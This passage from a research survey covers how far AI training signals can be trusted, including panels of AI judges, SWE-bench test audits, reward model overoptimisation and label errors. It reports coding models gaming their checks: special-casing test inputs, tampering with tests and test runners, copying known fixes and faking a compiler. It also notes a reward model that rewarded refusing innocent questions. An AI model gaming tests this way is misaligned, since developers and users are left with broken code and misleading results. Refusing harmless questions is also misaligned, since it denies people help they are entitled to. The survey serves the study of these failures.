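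Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a related bias when nine AI judges marked the written answers of 39 models. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%. Among 130 models, the more capable ones also made mistakes that were more alike. Goel and colleagues warn that this could weaken juries of AI judges as people come to depend on them more.

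### Panels of AI judges

Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how much shared errors weaken a panel of nine AI judges from seven companies. The judges decided whether one statement followed from, contradicted or was neutral towards another, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 judges with unrelated errors. Its majority verdict was right on 72.0% of items, whereas nine equally accurate judges with unrelated errors would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong.

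Choosing judges from different companies only lowered the correlation between their errors from about 0.44 to 0.39. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Kohli estimates that ten human raters would be equivalent to four to six raters with unrelated errors, so people share errors too, but less than these models do. That estimate treats the human raters as interchangeable, and on ambiguous items a verdict counted as wrong may only be a minority view.

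The panel barely beat its best member on this dataset, 72.0% to 71.8%, and did worse than its best member on two others. But a team can only identify the best judge if it already has the right answers. The average judge scored 67.5% on this dataset, so the panel was still a better choice than a judge picked at random.

*SynthAVE* (2026) gives stronger evidence for mixed panels, from labelling products for online shops. Its 21 combinations of model and prompt together outperformed every individual judge, even though correlated errors made them equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding another prompt.

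Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why less correlated errors may bring only a small benefit. Suppose two judges wrongly accept a share p and a share q of false claims, and their errors correlate at r. The share of false claims that both accept is:

pq + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

If two judges each accept 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.36, 9.8% of false claims pass both. Lowering r to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping r at 0.36 but halving each judge's error rate reduces it to 4.2%. In this example, using more accurate judges helps much more than using judges whose errors are less correlated.

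In tests of 15 open models, Gorbett and colleagues used small classifiers to read verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

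Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked two models separately about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. But if both accept the false statement and reject the true one, neither contradicts itself or the other, so the check misses the error.

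## Software tests as the judge of code

When the output is a computer program, developers can run it instead of having a human or AI judge it. A suite of unit tests measures whether the code gives the right results in the cases someone thought to test. This is narrower than the intended quantity, which is whether the code does what the person who asked for it wanted.

### From a bug report to a reward

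On GitHub, a website for sharing code, programmers propose a fix for a reported problem by submitting a pull request, which the project's maintainers may merge into the main code. A pull request often contains both the fix and new tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes how to turn pull requests into training tasks. Software separates the fix from the tests, restores the code to its earlier state, and writes a script that runs the tests. The script must fail on the old code and pass once the original fix is applied. In training, the model reads the problem report and edits the code, and it receives the reward if the script passes.

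People choose the tests beforehand, so an audit has to establish whether they chose well. Tests still seem safer than any rating as a training signal, because running the script involves no opinion and a confident tone earns nothing. The same code normally gets the same result, apart from a few tests that depend on the operating system or the version of the programming language. The result can also serve directly as the reward, without a reward model.

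### A wrong function that passes and a right one that fails

Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and a model writes this function in the language Python:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

The suite checks that [3, 7, 2] gives 7, [5] gives 5 and [0, 4] gives 4, and the function passes. But for [−3, −1] it returns 0, which isn't in the list, because it starts from 0 and no negative number is greater. Rerunning the same suite would not reveal the mistake.

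Suppose the suite also requires an empty list to produce an error with the exact message "list is empty", which was not in the task description. Python's built-in `max` function finds the largest number correctly, but its error message is worded differently, so a model that sensibly used `max` would fail. In training, this false fail would penalise correct code, just as the false pass in the earlier example would reward wrong code.

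### Screening SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is a benchmark for comparing coding models, with tasks drawn from 12 open-source Python projects. A model sees the problem report and the code but not the tests. Its patch, or change to the code, must pass tests that failed before the original fix and others that check that existing features still work. Although SWE-bench is not a training set, its tests come from pull requests, as the Qwen Team's do, so training tasks are likely to have faults similar to those in SWE-bench's tests.

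OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an effort to remove unfair tasks. One such task gave the model a bug report about a function ignoring one of its settings, but the test required a warning whose exact wording the project's developers had settled on in a discussion the model could not see.

OpenAI recruited 93 Python developers to review tasks from the SWE-bench benchmark. They first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. Three developers separately labelled each of 1,699 tasks, rating how vague the description was and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three reported a severe problem. The developers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI removed 68.3% in total. It chose 500 of the remaining tasks to form SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved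 33.2% of these, compared with 16% on the original SWE-bench, and its results also improved among tasks of similar difficulty.

Few label audits are this strict, but both scored questions about quality concerned unfairness to the model. Annotators could report tests that were too easy to pass, but only in a free-text box, so the screening was mainly for tests that fail correct code.

### What later audits found

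The research group Epoch AI, relying partly on this screening, estimated that 5–10% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported serious faults in 59.4% of 138 selected tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task.

Of the 138 tasks, 35.5% had tests that required particular implementation details. One suite imported a function, `get_annotation`, that the task never mentioned, so valid solutions failed before any tests ran. Another 18.8% had tests for features missing from the task description. For example, one pull request had fixed three problems with a mathematical function, but the task described only one.

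OpenAI chose the tasks because a strong model struggled with them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 tasks have no faults, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, are faulty, which is well above Epoch AI's estimate. Most of these faults are false fails, which the 2024 screening was designed to catch.

Other researchers looked for false passes. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that the benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch may violate requirements that those files don't cover. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write more tests, including some designed to reject deliberately faulty patches. They retested 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 leading systems. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%),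 and the top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The researchers examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand and attributed 47 rejections to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes.

In one example, Django, a framework for building websites, had to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used a text password, so 25 patches passed without converting other kinds of password to text. Yu and colleagues count these patches as wrong. But their summary of the task does not mention non-text passwords, so someone could reasonably call the new test a hidden requirement.

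In 53 of the 500 tasks, the tests that Yu and colleagues added at first required details peculiar to the original fix, and they corrected those tests. Excluding those tasks instead would reduce the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15%. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) cautions that 53 in 500 is the share of tasks with faulty added tests, not the share of valid patches that the tests reject.

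In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a lower rate of false passes than Yu and colleagues did. They had an AI agent inspect each passing patch and write tests for requirements it might have missed. They kept a test only if the original fix passed it, and a second agent checked that the task required the tested behaviour. On SWE-bench Verified, they rejected 7.6% of 805 passing attempts by a recent OpenAI model. Neither study's figure is an exact error rate for the benchmark. The studies examined different models, and Yu and colleagues derived their tests from the original fix, while Yao and colleagues started from the task description.

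### Contamination and the move to SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI's other reason for abandoning SWE-bench Verified was contamination, meaning that models have seen the tasks or answers in training. The tasks and their fixes come from public projects. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Because GPT-5 could see the answers and might have leaked them, a second model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

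Contamination and faulty tests are separate problems. A model can recite a memorised fix even when the tests are good, and removing the answers from its training data would not make `largest` work on negative numbers. But contamination can hide a faulty test. One set of tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that Django had introduced the parameter in about that version, and supplied it, so it passed partly because it knew Django's history.

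OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which leading models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which reported that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks were broken. Engineers reviewing the tasks found 249 faults, while OpenAI's AI-assisted review found 200. The two reviews differed most on tests that checked too little, which the engineers named as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark and the AI-assisted review for 4.1%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

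### Whether maintainers would accept the code

METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, has twice compared test results with human review. In its *Research Update* (2025), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of attempts. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its pull requests and judged that none was ready to merge.

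Four of those 15 had passed the tests, so the sample is very small. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one did not perform its main function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, whereas the original tasks had taken maintainers an average of 1.3 hours.

The second comparison was larger and used actual maintainers. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by five models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch, and they accepted only 68% of the human ones.

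To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. The models' adjusted scores averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

Some patches passed the tests but did not solve the problem or broke other code. These are false passes even if the tests were meant to check only whether the code works. Other patches worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions. Those flaws matter only if the developer also wants maintainable code, which most projects probably want from contributors.

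Maintainers rejected a third of the human-written patches that had already been merged, so their decisions are less reliable than tests, but they probably come closer to what a project needs. The models also got only one attempt and no feedback, so METR does not claim that they are incapable of writing acceptable code.

METR also asked maintainers about 31 patches from 27 tasks that had failed the tests, and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch in only one task. This is compatible with OpenAI's audit because OpenAI chose tasks that models kept failing, and because a patch can be wrong even when the test is unfair.

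### Passing tests without doing the task

Training reinforces whatever makes the tests pass. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined patches that other researchers had used to train a coding model and had kept because they passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of these patches alongside the correct fix, and 19.4% behaved differently in a case that the task described. Many of the differences were harmless, such as a change in the order of results. An AI reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong, and including a second AI reviewer's verdicts gave a range of 6.4–10.5%. In a second training set, the figure was 5.4%. No person checked these verdicts.

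Some of the wrong patches were incomplete, such as one that loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have. Others made an exception for the exact input the test used. Both kinds passed the tests, and the model learned from them.

The Qwen Team studied shortcuts such as a model finding the original fix instead of working it out. Before training, the team removed later changes from the projects' histories and cut off internet access where a task did not need it. Shortcuts still appeared, so the team added a monitor that reviewed everything the model did and reduced the reward for suspicious behaviour. The table shows averages over three versions of SWE-bench after training.

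| Share of attempts | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Used a shortcut, whether or not the tests passed | 37.8% | 1.3% |
| Passed the tests with a shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests without a shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |

The last two rows add up to the ordinary pass rate, which was 68.8% without the monitor and 61.1% with it. A team that looked only at test results would have preferred the unmonitored model, which took shortcuts in over a third of its attempts. During the unmonitored training, the pass rate could stay high while the share of honest passes fell, which is an example of overoptimisation.

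These figures depend on which shortcuts the monitor detects. The model lost reward for behaviour the monitor detected, so some of the improvement could come from shortcuts it missed, although the team kept updating the monitor. A model can also produce correct code by copying the original fix. The tests then correctly pass the patch, but they don't show that the model could have solved the problem itself.

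Carry-forward can also fail if a model can alter the tests. An earlier analysis by the Qwen Team found tampering with tests in 3.7% of training attempts and with the software that runs them in 8.3%. These attempts passed less often than average, so tampering did not seem to help in that setting.

### More tests and hidden tests

Developers could write more tests and hide them from the model. One test with negative numbers would catch the mistake in `largest`, and a model cannot copy expected answers that it never sees. Improving training tasks helps. For example, the Qwen Team used an AI judge to remove tasks with unclear instructions or tests that did not match the instructions. Training on the remaining tasks gave better results on two benchmarks and similar results on a third.

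Hidden tests are also good at exposing failures. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run visible tests of each feature, while hidden tests checked whether the same features worked together. All the models scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but their hidden scores varied widely. The gap between visible and hidden scores tended to be larger in bigger programs, and its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size.

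Zhao and colleagues overstate reward hacking by attributing the whole gap to it. Weaker models had larger gaps, so some of the gap probably reflects ordinary failures to make a complicated program work. One agent, however, wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs.

However, SWE-bench's tests were hidden from the start, and models still passed them with wrong code. Hiding a test doesn't make it cover more cases. If the hidden results also serve as rewards, training can still favour code that passes those tests and neglects the cases they omit. A hidden suite is more useful as an audit if developers keep its results out of training and don't use them to choose between models.

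Yao and colleagues applied their method to five benchmarks and found that tests written specially for a benchmark did not solve the problem either.

| Benchmark | Origin of the tests | Passing attempts | Rejected on closer inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Pull requests | 805 | 7.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Project changes, with human review | 751 | 29.2% |
| SkillsBench | Written for the benchmark | 55 | 18.2% |
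| DeepSWE | Written for the benchmark | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | Written for the benchmark | 28 | 53.6% |

The benchmarks differ in difficulty and in the models tested, so the table does not show that specially written tests are worse. On the last three benchmarks, Yao and colleagues also tried Yu and colleagues' method of adding tests before anyone has seen a model's answer. Those tests caught only 9.9% of the attempts that individual inspection had rejected. Many faults depended on how a particular patch worked, and test writers had not anticipated them.

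A stronger model can get around tests more easily, so a suite that is adequate for training one model may be inadequate for its successor. Rajan asked models to write patches that would pass the tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without solving the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 produced a passing patch that behaved differently from the correct fix on 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on an average of 57.8%. Not every difference is a mistake, and only 21.8% of tasks had a patch from the newer model that differed in a case the problem report described.

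Adding tests can also make a signal worse. When Rajan had a language model write tests to block wrong patches, 61.9% of the tests failed on the correct fix. Running every new test on that fix catches such mistakes, but a test that passes may still require an incidental detail of that fix. Yao and colleagues found that a cheaper version of their audit rejected 63.6% of passing attempts on the last three benchmarks, while the full version rejected 43.2%. The full version confirmed only about half of the cheaper version's rejections. They attribute this mainly to ambiguous tasks, which more testing cannot settle until someone decides what the task required.

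### Proofs that cover every case

Computer-checked proofs remove the problem of untested inputs. Someone writes a formal statement of what a program must do, and a person or an AI model writes a proof that the program does it. A proof checker, such as Lean, then verifies that every step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. For `largest`, the statement could be that, for every non-empty list, the result is in the list and no number in the list is greater. Nobody could prove this of the function above, because [−3, −1] is a counterexample. A proof for a corrected version would cover every non-empty list.

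The Qwen Team cites Rice's theorem to argue that a perfect verifier is unrealistic. The theorem implies that no program can decide, for every program, whether it behaves as intended. A proof checker can still work because it only has to verify a proof that someone has supplied.

A proof checker does not test whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, but the author forgot to require that the result be in the list. A function that adds up the numbers, ignoring minus signs, would return 12 for [3, 7, 2], and no number in that list is greater than 12. The proof would be valid for every list, and a model trained on the checker's verdict would earn the full reward for the wrong function. Running a second proof checker would not help, because it would check the same statement.

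A person therefore has to compare the statement with what they wanted. This is easy for `largest` because the statement is one sentence long, but much harder for a web page that should look good or a patch that maintainers should find easy to read.

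## Reward models that reproduce their labels accurately

Test results can be used directly in training, but human preferences are usually used to train a reward model first, because raters cannot score every answer a chatbot writes during training. The reward model must reproduce the raters' labels accurately and also give new answers the scores the raters would have given them. Developers mostly check this by measuring the reward model's accuracy on held-out labels, which can be high even when training on its scores makes the chatbot worse.

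### What held-out accuracy measures

A reward model's held-out accuracy on preferences is the share of unseen comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the answer raters preferred. It is rarely close to 100%, partly because raters disagree. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models of three sizes on two sets of human preferences, and average accuracy ranged from 66% to 71%.

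The held-out comparisons contain the same kinds of answers as the training comparisons, but a chatbot trained on the scores shifts towards answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 possible answers to a question and gives each equally often. The reward model ranks 999 of them correctly but gives its highest score to the last one, which is the worst. Only 0.2% of random pairs include that answer, so held-out accuracy is 99.8%. If training maximises the score without any limit, the chatbot will give the worst answer every time. If the bad answer were one in a million, a test of several thousand pairs would probably contain no mistakes, and training could still make the chatbot give that answer every time.

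A model trained on a fitted reward can fail even when the fitted reward approaches the right one as comparisons accumulate. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a theorem to this effect, which Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao published in 2023, for a simple class of rewards and the standard fitting method. In the same setting, training on a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the reward succeeds if the comparisons cover the relevant answers well enough.

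### An experiment with a known standard

According to an adage named after the economist Charles Goodhart, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quickly this happens to reward models. Human labels would have cost too much, so they replaced human raters with a reward model that had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labelled the one this "gold" model scored higher as the better answer. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a chatbot against a smaller model's scores and scored the results with the gold model.

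Because every label matches the gold model's scores, any gap between the two models' scores must come from what the smaller model failed to learn. With human raters, the labels could also differ from what people want, and Gao and colleagues note that their experiment leaves this out.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. Reinforcement learning instead changes the chatbot itself. For both, the researchers measured how far the answers had moved from the original chatbot's by the KL divergence, which is the average, over the new answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each has become. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in the gold score closely followed these curves:

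best-of-n: gain = d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β log d)

The constant α describes the initial benefit of optimising, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors cancel it. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. The table shows the first curve with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
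| 6 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 147 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 0.00 |

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The smaller model's learned score kept rising after the gold score had peaked, so someone who could see only the learned score would not have known when to stop.

Normally distributed error unrelated to the gold score cannot explain the fall, because answers with higher reward-model scores would still be better on average, as in the T + B + e model when tone was unrelated to correctness. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data, so the reward model learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it after extra length stops helping.

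Larger reward models and more labels both gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The researchers also found weak evidence that reward models with equal error on held-out labels withstand optimisation equally well. If so, held-out error would help in choosing between similar reward models, but it cannot show how far to optimise against the chosen one.

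### Larger models and other training methods

The 2022 experiment used models that are small by today's standards. Aouad and colleagues repeated its best-of-n design with learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and a gold model of 70 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score reached with each reward model. This peak rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of M, so each further gain of the same size takes many more comparisons than the last.

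They also proved an upper limit of this form for a simplified setting with normally distributed rewards. If every comparison is relevant to every prompt, a thousand comparisons can support a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and a million at most 5.4. In the experiment, the square-root formula explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest reward model, but a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain. A straight line explained only 57.1%, which makes the slow growth much clearer than the exact shape.

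Some methods train a chatbot directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. Training with written rubrics can produce the same pattern. In a medical experiment from *Rubric Dropout*, the training judge's score rose to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined.

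*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an imperfect reward does not always lead to a decline. For example, an error that raises every score equally does no harm because it leaves the ranking unchanged. The damage depends on whether the errors favour answers that training can easily produce.

Later results also weaken the idea that the reward model with the best held-out performance is the best one to train on. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models with top benchmark scores often failed to improve a chatbot when the two had been built from different starting models. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that reward models that reason before giving a score consistently beat simpler ones on validation tests. This advantage shrank, and often reversed, once developers trained a chatbot on the scores.

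### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should help. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by training five copies of a network from scratch, each with a different random seed, and then fitting each copy to the labels five times. The resulting 25 reward models had almost the same held-out accuracy, with a standard deviation below one percentage point on both preference datasets. Yet when two models from different copies scored the same 16 answers, they ranked different answers highest more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased this disagreement because it moved the chatbot towards answers that the labels gave little information about.

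Combining five reward models helped. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, a larger reward model preferred the answers chosen by a single reward model to the original chatbot's answers 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with five models trained from the same starting copy and 90% with five trained from different copies. Overoptimisation during reinforcement learning also became rarer, especially with different copies. But the larger reward model was trained on the same labels as the others. When the researchers used a separate language model as the evaluator, they found more overoptimisation, so a judge trained on the same labels can rate answers too highly.

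Some errors remained in the combined reward because all five models shared them. In a dataset of helpful conversations, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were in list form. After training on the combined reward, about half of the chatbot's answers were in list form. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers, which lowers the risk of error but makes a summary less informative. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that disagreement among reward models is useful for borderline answers, but that the models can all be wrong in the same way about answers far from their training data.

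*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that combining more reward models moves the trained model towards the one that the gold reward would produce, provided the reward models are right on average. If they share a bias, as the human raters who all liked a confident tone did, the trained model instead approaches the one that the biased reward would produce.

A second reward model can expose errors in the first if it does not share them. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), a reward model for harmlessness rewarded a chatbot for refusing innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. A different reward model, which the researchers had kept out of training, penalised the same refusals.

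### Swapped labels

Held-out accuracy is also a poor way to detect damaged labels. Wu, whose participants seldom noticed when someone swapped their choices, tested how swapped labels affect a reward model. Wu took 160,800 comparisons from HH-RLHF, swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them, and measured the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers on intact test data. The gap halved with 16.3% of training labels swapped in a model with 86 million parameters, and with 32.6% swapped in one with 2 billion.

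Randomly swapping labels barely changed accuracy. In the smaller model, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. Random swaps, like the labels of raters who guess at random, shrink the better answer's lead but usually leave it ahead, and accuracy depends only on which answer ranks first.

A smaller gap between scores is not necessarily harmful, because halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged. Changes in ranking are more worrying. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model ranked 11% of test pairs in the opposite order from the model trained on intact labels. With 30% swapped, it reversed 20%, though some of these reversals would probably occur between any two training runs. The correlation between score and answer length also rose, from 0.16 with intact labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped, so random label errors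 seem to have made the reward model rely more on length, a superficial feature.

The damage also depended on which labels were wrong. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs that a reward model separated least clearly nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping them on the 30% it separated most clearly left the signal largely intact. Raters are probably least reliable on close comparisons, so real errors may do more damage than random ones.

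Wu then used each reward model to choose the best of up to 64 answers, with the model trained on intact labels as the gold standard. When half the labels were swapped, selection did not improve the answers, although the reward model's own score for the chosen answer kept rising as the number of answers grew. Both results are expected, because labels that are wrong half the time carry no information, and the highest of 64 scores cannot be lower than the highest of 32. This case could also have been detected from accuracy, which fell by 17.4 points. The stronger finding is that accuracy changes little when 10% or 20% of labels are wrong.

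The test labels were intact, but a developer could not count on that. If 10% of the test labels were swapped as well, a reward model that is right on 67% of intact labels would score about 64%. The developer could not tell whether swapped labels, raters' disagreements or a weak model had lowered the score. Wu found that statistical tests can detect even 10% swapping, but the tests require several trained models or a reference known to be clean.

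### Correct labels with a clue beside them

Even if every label is right, a model can learn something other than what the labels were meant to teach. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, trained three language models of 8 or 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. The metadata beside each option was always "Reward: 5" for the correct option and "Reward: 0" for the wrong ones. A model could therefore get every training question right either by working out the answer or by finding the 5.

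When the researchers moved the 5 to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97–100% of the time. Models trained on the same questions without the numbers chose it 12–16% of the time in the main comparison. Training with the nonsense word "Florp" in place of "reward" had the same effect. Telling two of the models to ignore the annotation made almost no difference.

With the numbers removed, the models still answered 72–78% of questions correctly, so a developer who tested them only on plain questions would have seen nothing wrong. But an ordinary accuracy test would have caught the failure on a set of maths problems, where accuracy without the clue dropped to 32–41%, compared with 81–87% for models trained with a clue that was right only half the time.

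Jia and Wu withdrew one of their results. In an early run, they tagged the right option "correct answer" but gave the high reward to another option, and they reported that the model followed the reward 78.6% of the time. They could not reproduce this result and had not recorded the software versions. In later runs, the model followed the reward at most 14% of the time and usually followed the tag.

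The clues were artificial, and the study did not measure how often real training data contain similar ones. It also did not use a learned reward model. Some of the tendency may exist before training on annotated questions, since a model trained on general instructions, with no annotated questions, followed the misleading number 59.7% of the time. However, quality scores and ratings do sometimes accompany training examples. Moving or removing this extra information while keeping the question fixed would show whether a model had come to depend on it, but auditing the labels or recording their provenance would not.

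### Limiting how far training moves the model

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the KL divergence, to keep the chatbot close to its original behaviour, where the reward model is most accurate. In the example of the 1,000 answers, always giving the worst answer requires a KL divergence of 6.9. With a limit of 1, the chatbot can give that answer at most 22% of the time. If the chatbot had originally given the bad answer one time in a million, the maximum would be just under 10%. A limit protects best against the reward model's errors on answers that the chatbot almost never gave before training.

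It protects less well against errors on common answers. In the earlier sycophancy example, training raised the share of answers that endorsed a user's mistake from 30% to 54%. That shift requires a KL divergence of only 0.12, less than the 0.19 from picking the better of two answers. KL divergence measures how much behaviour has changed, without distinguishing improvement from harm.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a more extreme case in a model trained on legal questions. Between training steps 15 and 45, its reward rose while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL divergence was still below 0.01, which would have given a developer little cause for alarm. That figure may not be comparable with those above, because software commonly averages KL divergence over tokens, in which case the total for a long answer would be much larger.

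Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. For a given KL divergence, it raised the learned score but not the gold score. They caution that this may depend on their training settings. Eisenstein and colleagues found the penalty useful alongside better reward models, since it limits the reward models' influence without correcting their errors. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a "last-resort hedge" and notes that some recent large training runs have succeeded without it. Those runs used rewards such as rule-based checks of reasoning problems, where a model may have to change a lot to improve.

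There may be better ways to keep the reward accurate than using a KL penalty to hold the chatbot near the original. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training towards regions where small changes to the model hardly affect the reward, and finds that reward models tend to be more accurate there. This worked better than a KL penalty in its experiments. Periodically updating the penalty's reference from the original chatbot to a newer version also kept the reward more accurate, although it lets the chatbot move further overall.

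Developers can also collect fresh labels on the chatbot's new answers and retrain the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance into k rounds adds βd log k to the gold score. Going from one round to two would add as much as going from two to four. Fresh labels correct what the reward model has failed to learn from the raters, but they repeat any error the raters share.

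Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the permitted KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which gives a rule for scaling the limit but not its exact value. Researchers in these experiments could find the peak because they had a gold score. Developers who train on human preferences need some other measure of the intended quantity to tell when further training has stopped helping.

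## Proposals for checking a signal against what it is meant to measure

Developers without a gold score can check their signal in other ways. Proposals range from writing an argument about which conclusions a score can support to following up with users for months, and they differ in the resources they require and the faults they miss.

### Writing down the validity argument

The check that takes the least work is to write down what a score should measure and what would have to be true for it to measure that. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, argue that machine learning researchers tend to build an instrument from a loose idea without first defining the idea. In their main example, a team wants to measure text that demeans social groups. It picks the groups, lists ways of demeaning people (such as comparing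 them to animals), and has annotators count each one. Someone may then point out that the list leaves out slurs, or the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational". People without technical training can find these faults in the definition if the team has written it down, whereas finding a fault in the instrument, such as a bug that drops one item from the total, takes an engineer.

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) start from an existing measurement and ask which claims it can support. For each claim, they ask whether it concerns something observable or a construct, whether it goes beyond what was measured, and whether it depends on an intermediate construct. For example, high scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, support the claim that a model can answer similar multiple-choice questions. The claim that the model reasons like a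 graduate student needs much more evidence, although Anthropic has presented GPQA scores under that heading.

For the claim "this reward measures helpfulness", the argument might look like this.

| Inference | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The reward predicts which answers raters prefer | High accuracy on held-out comparisons | Accuracy near chance |
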